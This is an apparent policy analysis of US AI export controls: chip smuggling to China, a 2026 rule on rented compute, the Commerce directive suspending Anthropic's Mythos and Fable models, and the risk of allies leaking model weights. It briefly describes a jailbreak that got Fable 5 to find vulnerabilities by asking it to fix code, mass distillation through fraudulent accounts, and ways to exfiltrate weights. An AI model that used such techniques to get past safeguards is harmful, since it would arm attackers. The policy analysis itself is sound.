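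In the listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced computing products, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. That is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and it is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang when they described their investigation the week before. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, complained that the listing omits the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

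### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 was launched in 2022, and a newer, more powerful B200 counts as more than two H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million and does not include rented chips outside China.

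Epoch arrived at this figure by estimating the same flow in two ways. On the supply side, it added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most, because 100,000 detected chips imply 400,000 in all if reporters and prosecutors have found a quarter of smuggled chips, which is roughly Epoch's central guess, but a million if they have found a tenth. Epoch considers any detection rate from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This method gives a median of about 530,000.

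For the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the likely number of resellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, some with a handful of chips and others with thousands. The median result was about 700,000 chips, which Epoch combined with its other estimate.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 chips in the list of cases, and no court has ruled on either case. The agreement with earlier estimates also offers limited reassurance, because Epoch took much of its reseller method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that had put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips. CNAS (2025) described some of its own data on sellers' stock as "patchy and likely unreliable".

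In customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Trade statistics from two countries seldom match exactly, partly because they can assign a product's origin differently. But smugglers have a strong reason to mislead officials in Malaysia and less reason to mislead those in China, so smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. The gap is probably the best evidence that smuggling totals billions of dollars, because it does not depend on a guess about undetected cases.

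C4ADS documented far less. It found purchases of 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, by Chinese research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. An earlier study had found $6.48 million worth of similar purchases. C4ADS also traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Together these come to about $22 million. At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost between $10 billion and $16 billion, several hundred times as much.

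The two organizations counted different things. C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it. Chinese institutions often buy GPUs as part of large contracts with several suppliers, and a smuggler who falsifies a customs form is unlikely to write "H100" on it. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem. The figures may also include some legitimate shipments, since chips can go to Vietnam for testing.

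The $22 million covers only what careless or confident buyers left in the records, while Epoch tried to estimate all the smuggling. There is good evidence that smuggling was far larger than C4ADS could document. The claim that it supplied a third of China's computing power is much less certain, since the true share could be about a sixth or more than half.

### The rule of November 2026

A new BIS rule released on November 16, 2026, took effect three days later. It also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's unenforced control on model weights.

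To curb smuggling, companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS will decide applications case by case. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports them every month.

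The other part covers renting and applies worldwide, including to the Gulf data centres that house chips for G42. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary is treated as based where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

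Total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's power, is roughly the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832. A data centre therefore passes the 12 million threshold with 758 H100s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). With Nvidia's newer B300, it takes only 223 chips. The rule also covers operators much smaller than Megaspeed, since Nvidia found over a hundred times more GPUs at Megaspeed's sites than the 758 H100s needed to pass the threshold.

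The rule also tries to close the obvious ways around the limit:

- A Chinese customer can't simply spread its work over several small sites, because data centres that share work count together.
- A company from elsewhere can't rent the chips freely in order to train or supply models for a user in China. It is less clear how this affects AI services sold to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.
- If a data centre won't say who owns its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knew about a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
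- Chips that a data centre already owns can come under the rule if the centre begins renting them to Chinese companies.

Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing to such companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant", though it suggests that anything above 12 million units would probably count. The law firms agree that only existing rental arrangements get the 90 days, although The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that the whole rule would start after that period. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

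A data centre needs no licence if it provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, and the exporter reports this to BIS. The rental limit also applies to American-owned data centres. A US company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million units' worth to Chinese customers. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never been exported, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Virginia.

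### Whether BIS had the authority

Lawyers doubt that BIS can regulate renting without a new law. BIS had advised that a company providing computing power ships nothing to the customer, so there was no export to license. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that, in supporting the bill, BIS appears to have assumed that the law needed to change.

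BIS relies on its authority over the chips themselves. It says a data centre makes a "transfer" within the country when it starts renting its chips for a forbidden use, even though the chips have not moved. This argument is fairly strong for new sales, because BIS already sets conditions on how exports are used. It looks weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago, even though the export rules still apply to them.

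BIS now says that part of this restriction has existed since 2023, when it restricted exports of chips "for" Chinese companies. It reads that rule as covering any data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half the computing power, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement at the time that it was still considering a response, so a company accused of breaking the 2023 rule would have a good defence.

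### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Neither government rejected the rule. Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that use it to evade them. He also offered to help American officials check chips in Singapore, and said his government knew exactly how data centres there were using them. That may well be true, but the largest gap in Megaspeed's accounts concerns hardware spread across several countries.

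Malaysia has more to lose, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, some of it to serve Chinese customers. In June 2025 its government said it was verifying the report about the engineers with hard drives. After the new rule, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply, though he was unsure how it would affect their financing. Earlier that month he had said they would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use is a useful check because a company that claims to run 10,000 GPUs but uses only enough electricity for 2,000 may have sent the rest elsewhere.

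The exemption for American companies caused some resentment. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom company, needs a licence for new chips, while an American competitor may not need one. "So two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times article *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singtel expected little effect because its service has mainly public-sector and research customers in Singapore.

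The Commerce Department says in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or more blacklistings. This gave both governments another reason to cooperate, though they did not stress it in public.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Washington has punished companies in allied countries before. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, secretly sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries and Japan coordinated their export controls, and the export papers described the machines as a simpler type. The technology was largely Japanese and Norwegian, so the sales breached a shared embargo more than they diverted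 American technology. Congress still imposed sanctions in 1988. For three years, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company were barred from selling to the United States, and the parent company Toshiba was barred from US government contracts. Pentagon officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which would cost billions of dollars to counter. Critics replied that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and that John Walker, an American spying for Moscow, had already revealed how easily the US Navy could hear them.

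## SK Telecom's access to Claude Mythos, 2026

The Commerce Department had already tried to control remote access in 2026 before its November rule on rented chips. For 18 days in June, it treated access to two AI models from Anthropic, an American AI company, as an export in itself. Anthropic had given a South Korean telecom carrier access to Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and White House officials suspected the carrier of ties to China. The carrier never held the model's weights, and no public evidence shows that anything the model produced reached China.

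### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the first version of Claude Mythos, in April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release because an attacker can use a newly found flaw as easily as a defender can fix it. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and institutions use Mythos to look for flaws in software they made or depended on. On June 2 it added 150 organizations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic did not name them, but Herald Business reports that the South Korean ones included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix, the carrier SK Telecom and the government's internet security agency.

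The following week Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards meant to block hacking and other dangerous uses. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic planned to offer it to Glasswing members as an upgrade. SK Telecom joined Glasswing before the release, so it may have used only Mythos Preview, although some Korean reports refer to Mythos 5.

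Members had only remote access to Mythos. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models normally stay on servers in the United States, so SK Telecom could have passed on answers or a login but not the model itself.

Even a single answer from Mythos could have been valuable. For example, an engineer might have asked it to check a router's software, and it might have found a previously unknown flaw. A Chinese intelligence agency that obtained the answer could have broken into other networks that used the same router until its maker fixed the flaw. Closing the engineer's account would have prevented further questions, but the agency would still have had the answer.

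### The list of 111 and the 50 others

The Washington Post reported on June 15 that Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organizations due to get early access to a new version of Mythos. Officials reviewed and approved the list. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more organizations already had access. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that identifying them took several days. Among the names, officials found a South Korean carrier that they believed had ties to China.

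The two groups total about 161 organizations, close to the 150 that Anthropic announced on June 2, and they may be roughly the same ones. If so, the government could have known how many members Anthropic was adding without knowing who all of them were. The "50 more" might instead mean Glasswing's earlier members, who also numbered about 50, but SK Telecom was not one of them.

Anthropic apparently broke an understanding rather than a law. A presidential order of June 2 had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government and deliberately avoided a licensing system. The complaint against Anthropic resembles the one against Israel over the Harpy upgrade, when U.S. officials were angry partly because Israel had not told them about the work.

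Wired later identified the carrier as SK Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which summarizes Wired's report, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access shortly after the June 2 expansion. Anthropic did so immediately, and at that point nobody had threatened it with export controls. The Post's sources said officials had been considering such controls for weeks. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed controls among themselves before mentioning them to Anthropic.

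### How strong the China ties were

The Post had not named the carrier, so reporters asked all three of South Korea's large carriers. LG Uplus, which uses Huawei equipment in its mobile network, said it had never applied for Mythos, and KT also denied any connection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. SK Telecom, the only one of the three with access, said that nobody had confirmed the anonymous officials' claims and that there was no basis for linking the company to China.

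That denial goes too far if it means that SK Telecom has no business in China, since the company's own sustainability report lists a holding company in Beijing. However, Tom's Hardware reports that the carrier earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024, well under a thousandth of its revenue, and employed seven people there.

SK Telecom used to have much closer ties to China. In 2004 it formed a joint venture, UNISK, with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. Two years later it bought $1 billion of China Unicom bonds, which it converted into a stake of about 6.6 percent. It sold the stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion but still holds an interest in UNISK worth roughly $17 million.

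SK Telecom also told Dong-Ilbo that it uses no Chinese equipment (*美, 앤스로픽 AI 외국인 차단뒤엔…中연계 의심 韓통신사*, 2026). But Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* says all three carriers are understood to have Huawei equipment in their fixed-line networks. SK Telecom may have meant only its mobile network, the kind of network American officials have usually complained about in South Korea.

SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, has larger Chinese interests through its other companies, with extensive holdings in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Tom's Hardware takes these to be the real concern. However, SK hynix, another SK Group company, received Mythos access in the same expansion, and there is no report that the White House asked Anthropic to cut it off. If the group's Chinese business had been the whole problem, SK hynix would have been a more obvious target.

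On the public facts, SK Telecom's alleged ties to China are weak, but officials may have had intelligence about the company that they have not released. They may also have worried that a carrier was an attractive target for Chinese hackers, since South Korean telecom companies had suffered damaging breaches the year before. That risk of theft from an ally would exist even if the company had no ties to China.

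### Did anything reach China?

The most serious public claim comes from one unnamed source, "a person familiar with the matter", who told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor, which reported this on June 13, did not know which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. The article also mentioned that China could try to copy the model through distillation, but did not report that China had done so.

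The "China-linked group" was probably SK Telecom. Two days later, the Post described the same kind of suspected connection to China, and Gizmodo treated the two reports as being about the same concern. If they were, the group was a customer that Anthropic had given an account and had not broken in, and Semafor's report adds no evidence of access by anyone in China.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not mention China or SK Telecom. The company says the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had so far offered only verbal evidence about a way around Fable's safeguards. By this account, the government did not cite China as a reason for the directive, although it had told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom not long before.

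Anthropic's records should show SK Telecom's prompts and Mythos's responses, and perhaps any logins from unexpected places, but they couldn't show who read the responses in Seoul or forwarded them. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such records, so a leak remains possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

### The directive of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence to export, re-export or transfer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, and it counted access to the models as an export. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without creating a general rule.

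The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The department's regulations let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will go to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

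The second ground is diversion, and the lawyers thought the models' reported hacking ability gave it some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreigner, whether Canadian or Chinese.

Either ground is also hard to apply to a model. Export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. It also did not explain why the department's long-standing advice on remote access no longer applied. The November rule, which relied on authority over chips, was more cautious.

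Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued to overturn the directive. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority.

Blocking only foreigners would have satisfied the letter, but Anthropic said it could not do this on short notice. It would have had to check the citizenship of everyone using each account, including the foreign employees of American customers. Its own foreign staff would also have lost access. That night it took both models offline for everyone but kept its other models available.

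### The jailbreak complaint

The immediate trigger was probably a different dispute, over a jailbreak, which is a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had found that they could use Fable 5 to discover vulnerabilities by asking it to read code and fix its flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the administration.

An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted because of the jailbreak, after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it.

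Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few simple, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They called models of this class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

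Anthropic was defending its own product, but the directive was still a poor response to a jailbreak. American criminals could use the jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals, and the directive did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans. It was also not needed to stop SK Telecom from using Mythos, because the carrier had already lost its access.

The White House probably lost confidence in Anthropic because of the two disputes together. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, summarizing Wired, gives this explanation, and officials cited by the Post gave much the same one. On this view, the SK Telecom episode had made officials doubt that Anthropic could control who used its models, so they were less willing to accept its assurances about the jailbreak. Some observers suspected that Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons also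 played a part, but Sacks denied this.

### How Washington eased the controls

On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the decision let Anthropic supply the model to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The exemption did not cover foreign organizations or users of Fable.

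A second letter, dated June 30, removed the licence requirement for both models, including for access by foreigners inside the United States. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's wording that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

Mythos 5 returned on different terms. Anthropic announced that it had restored the model for a set of American organizations and was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing members, both American and foreign. No export rule now barred Anthropic from supplying foreign members, but it was not going to do so until it had consulted the government.

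*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. This influence resembles what Washington gained over Israeli exports to China after 2005. The government has no formal veto, but a company that depends on its goodwill has good reason to ask first. Allied companies may find an informal system harder to deal with than licensing, because it has no published criteria and no formal decision to appeal.

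### How allies reacted

The directive had made no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. According to Techzine, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it could not have access. Some early users kept their access to Mythos. Techzine inferred that Anthropic was deciding case by case, with American export restrictions in mind, but did not know the criteria.

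The public reaction in South Korea was mild. SK Telecom denied the allegation but did not attack the directive. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the company hoped Washington and Anthropic would settle the matter through talks. Korean carriers were more worried that a long dispute would draw them into an argument about AI security so soon after their own breaches.

Anthropic did not end its relationship with SK Telecom either. On June 17, five days after the directive, it opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's science ministry that named the carrier among Anthropic's local partners. Anthropic would have been unlikely to do this if it had found that SK Telecom was passing Mythos's answers to China. But the partnership did not have to include Mythos, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep it.

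### Sales to Chinese companies in Singapore

While the White House was cutting off a South Korean carrier with seven employees in China, Chinese companies could buy access to strong American models through ordinary commercial contracts. Google and OpenAI had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The National. The Pentagon has blacklisted all three parent companies, but the blacklist did not prohibit these sales.

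Google told The National that it complied with all trade laws and closed accounts that broke its terms. It also argued that refusing to sell in certain places would not prevent distillation. That is partly right, since a determined customer can open accounts under false names elsewhere. But a company that knows its customer is an Alibaba subsidiary can refuse the sale or watch the account closely. OpenAI said it had recently suspended access for users affiliated with Alibaba over concerns about illicit use.

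SK Telecom's case differed in that the carrier had a restricted model with unusual hacking abilities, while Google and OpenAI were apparently selling Chinese-owned companies their ordinary commercial services. A government could reasonably control the restricted model more tightly. It is harder to justify treating a South Korean company's slight Chinese ties as disqualifying while letting sellers decide whether to supply Chinese-owned companies.

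### Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba

On June 10, two days before the directive, Anthropic wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities. According to Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, Anthropic alleged that operators tied to Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5.

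That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer might ask Claude that many questions in a day, so each account could have looked like an ordinary customer's. To find the campaign, Anthropic would have had to notice what the accounts had in common, such as similar questions or shared payment details.

The figures and the attribution to Alibaba are Anthropic's own. The company had a commercial interest, since it was asking Washington for protection against Chinese competitors while investors were considering its planned share offering. But it could see the traffic, and its allegation is far more specific than anything officials have said about SK Telecom. Anthropic also accused the Chinese government of complicity, which account records alone could hardly prove.

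Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February against three other Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported its claim that they had got around its geographical restrictions. According to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), export controls in force that June did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Anthropic's terms of service forbid it, but a company in China has little reason to fear a lawsuit for breaking them.

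If the allegation is true, Alibaba needed no help from an ally. It went to the American supplier directly and hid who it was.

### What distillation can carry across

Through distillation, a model trained on Claude's answers can learn how Claude approaches the kinds of problems in those answers. If a million of them show Claude finding and fixing mistakes in code, the new model will probably get better at fixing code. But it will learn little about subjects the questions didn't cover, and it can't directly copy an ability that safeguards kept Claude from showing.

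Training on Claude's answers is a way to improve an already capable model, not to build one from nothing. If the 28.8 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), they would total about 29 billion tokens. Developers now commonly train large models on more than 10 trillion tokens, so Claude's answers would make up less than 0.3 percent of the training data. They could still be valuable, because a model learns more from a good worked solution than from an average web page.

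Kundu reports that the alleged campaign was meant to help Qwen match some of the abilities of Mythos Preview. But that model was open only to Glasswing members, and Fable 5 came out after the campaign ended. Unless some of the fraudulent accounts got into Glasswing, which nobody has alleged, they were querying weaker versions of Claude. Alibaba could have used those to improve Qwen's coding and security skills, but not to copy abilities that only Mythos had.

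That would have made Glasswing accounts attractive to a distiller, though SK Telecom had access for less than two weeks. If 100 of its employees had each asked Mythos 26 questions a day for ten days, they would have produced 26,000 exchanges, less than a thousandth of the number in the Alibaba allegation. Software could have sent far more, but Anthropic would have had a good chance of noticing that much traffic from one named customer. If anything harmful leaked from SK Telecom, it was more likely a few specific software flaws than enough material to copy the model.

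## Would model weights held by an ally travel onward?

SK Telecom never had Mythos's weights. An ally that did hold a model's weights could pass on the model itself. The argument that this might happen depends on four claims:

- An ally has the weights because the developer licensed a copy to it, because a data centre on its soil hosts them, or because it stole them.
- Its government, a company there or a spy inside either may pass a copy to a rival.
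- The United States would not notice, or could not stop the copy in time.
- The rival would gain something that it could not soon get another way.

### Who makes the argument and who opposes it

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contains the clearest official statement of this concern and created the first US export control on model weights. BIS wrote that sending advanced models to any foreign country raises the risk of theft or diversion, and that "there is risk even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with strong export controls. It considered weights riskier than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

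BIS saw a real risk in allies holding model weights, but one that good security could make acceptable. It said American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it let companies from 18 close partners receive weights without a licence under certain conditions.

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports that US allies and AI industry leaders also objected, arguing that it could weaken competitiveness and innovation. But some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

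When the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, BIS complained that the rule burdened companies and strained relations with countries given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries".

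Most of these objections are about the burden of the controls, especially the limits on chips. They could all be right even if weights in allied countries were likely to leak. Kessler's phrase comes closer to addressing whether weights would leak, but even a trustworthy government can employ a spy.

### Does any ally have the weights?

Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that American developers have traditionally run their best models on their own servers and sold access to them. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. In January 2025 BIS judged that developers kept tight control of the most advanced closed models, while the weights of weaker ones were already stored around the world.

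A developer can host a model abroad without giving the host country a copy if it keeps control of the machines, as Microsoft considered doing in Abu Dhabi. The local authorities could still seize the machines, but seizing them is harder than copying a file from their own computers.

An ally's defence ministry might insist on controlling its own copy so that the model works on an isolated network during a war. That would be a licensed copy in the full sense, but it is unclear whether any ally has such a copy of a leading American model. There is no well-documented case of an ally stealing one, though friendly states do spy on each other and a successful theft might stay secret. The argument is therefore mostly about arrangements governments and companies may make in future.

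### Would the ally pass them on?

An ally has a good reason to keep a powerful model to itself. If its intelligence service uses the model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, giving China the model would help China find and fix them. The ally would still have its copy, but it would lose the advantage of having a model China lacks.

This probably restrains a government that sees the rival as a threat. It works less well on one that doesn't, such as Israel in the 1990s, which did not consider China an enemy. Such a government might also see little loss in trading a model, because it can hand over a copy and keep using its own, which it can't do with a missile.

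A company in the allied country may care more about a Chinese customer than about its country's advantage. An employee may need money or, like Klaus Fuchs, believe in the other side's cause. So the ally's interest in secrecy is evidence that its government will not pass on the weights, but only weak evidence that they will not leak.

An ally that had stolen the weights would have to be even more careful. It could not sell them without revealing the theft to the buyer, and American intelligence might then learn of it from a source in the buyer's government. A deliberate sale of stolen weights is therefore probably the least likely way for them to reach a third country.

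But a rival's spy inside the thief's own laboratory could take the file even if nobody offered it for sale. The thief also couldn't ask the developer for help protecting it, or report the loss if it disappeared. A stolen copy could be easier to steal than the original, although the thief might reduce this risk by telling very few people about it.

### Would Washington notice in time?

The United States had more than a year to stop Israel from delivering the Phalcon radar system to China, but a thief could copy a two-terabyte model out of a data centre in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

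A host can slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about four kilobytes as text, so a limit of one megabit per second would allow about 110,000 such answers an hour. Copying the weights through the same connection would take about six months, which would give security staff a reasonable chance to notice. The limit would not stop someone who could plug a drive into the machine, or a host who was free to change the setting.

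American threats to Israel's aid and access to technology stopped the Phalcon sale and the Harpy upgrade, which is a serious objection to the claim that nobody could stop a transfer. With weights, the threat has to work before a copy reaches China, because afterward Washington can punish the ally but can't get the copy back. A government that expects to lose American chips or intelligence has a strong reason to guard the file and prosecute anyone who sells it.

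Washington would also have to know whom to punish. If five countries had identical files and a copy turned up in China, the file would not reveal its source. A developer could mark each country's copy with different changes to the weights, too small to affect the model's answers, so that it could tell which copy had leaked. But it would need to examine the leaked file, and retraining might make the marks harder to detect.

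### What would a rival gain?

Model weights are useless without chips to run them, but a small group of users would not need many. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s. Four servers with eight chips each would hold it, with some memory left for the calculations. They could support a team of hackers or weapons engineers, though not millions of ordinary users.

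Chip controls would therefore limit what China could do with a stolen model, but the model would still be useful. A foreign data centre can rent about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering the November 2026 rule, enough to run more than 20 copies of this model. China also has far more chips than that at home, many of them smuggled.

A model also loses value as better ones appear. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 about two months later. In its 2025 rule, BIS treated 12 months as roughly one generation when deciding how far some foreign computing clusters should stay behind the largest American ones. By that measure, weights that took a year to reach a rival would arrive a generation late, or more than a generation late if developers kept up their 2026 pace. By contrast, China kept its Harpy drones for nearly two decades, and they were probably worth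 studying for much of that time.

But an old model can still do everything it did when it was new. If it could find a flaw in a common router in June, it could find the same flaw a year later unless someone had fixed it. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would remain just as dangerous after a better model came out. BIS warned that a terrorist group with the weights could have permanent use of a model's full abilities.

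The weights would also be more useful for distillation than an account with the developer. The rival could remove the safeguards and generate as many answers as its chips allowed, and the developer could not notice the traffic or cut off access. A Chinese AI company could train its next model on those answers, so it might still benefit after the stolen model was out of date.

How much it matters if weights travel onward depends on what the rival already has. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. A government can control a model only if it adds to what an adversary could do with the models already available, or it can control any model with a dangerous ability. The best argument for the first approach is that controlling abilities available everywhere hurts American companies and allies while denying an adversary little. The best argument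 for the second is that "you can't un-export a capability", so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

For weights held by an ally, the first approach seems better for most models, because a leak would do little harm if China can already download something nearly as good. The second is more convincing for a model like Mythos, which few organizations could use, because a few months of exclusive hacking ability could do lasting damage. Hoefer also doubts that the agencies have enough technical knowledge to judge what a model adds. If he is right, they may choose the second approach simply because it is easier to apply.

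A leak might also spread beyond one rival. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. The same would happen if a thief posted the weights online, and criminals everywhere could then use the model.

### An example with invented odds

Past disputes over weapons and chips are a biased guide to how often allies leak American technology. Newspapers and auditors write about suspected diversions but seldom about an ally that has kept its American missiles secure for 30 years, which makes diversion look more common than it is. Undetected leaks have the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

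Invented numbers can at least show how small risks add up. Suppose five holders each have a copy of the weights for two years, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it to a rival. That makes ten holder-years. The chance of getting through all ten without a leak is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one leak is the rest:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

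If the yearly chance is 0.5 percent, the result is only about 5 percent. But with twenty holders at that rate, it returns to 18 percent, so sharing the file more widely can cancel out the benefit of better security. If the model is worth little after the first year, only five holder-years count, and the original 18 percent falls to just under 10.

This calculation assumes that the holders' risks are independent, which is unlikely. They might all use the same security software, for example. Suppose the only danger is a flaw in that software, with a 2 percent chance each year that a rival finds it and steals the weights from all five. The chance of a leak over two years is then 1 − 0.98^2, or about 4 percent, although each holder's risk is the same as before.

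Shared software doesn't always lower the total risk. A rival would put more effort into attacking a system that protected five copies, which could raise the yearly chance of theft well above 2 percent. The holders' risks could also be linked in other ways. The rival might learn from a leak at one site how to steal from the others, or a failed attempt might lead all the holders to improve their security.

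The holders would also differ in risk. If one had a 10 percent yearly risk and the other four had none, the average would still be 2 percent and the two-year total would be 19 percent, close to the original result. But moving the copy at the risky site would remove the whole risk, while improving security at the other four would not reduce it.

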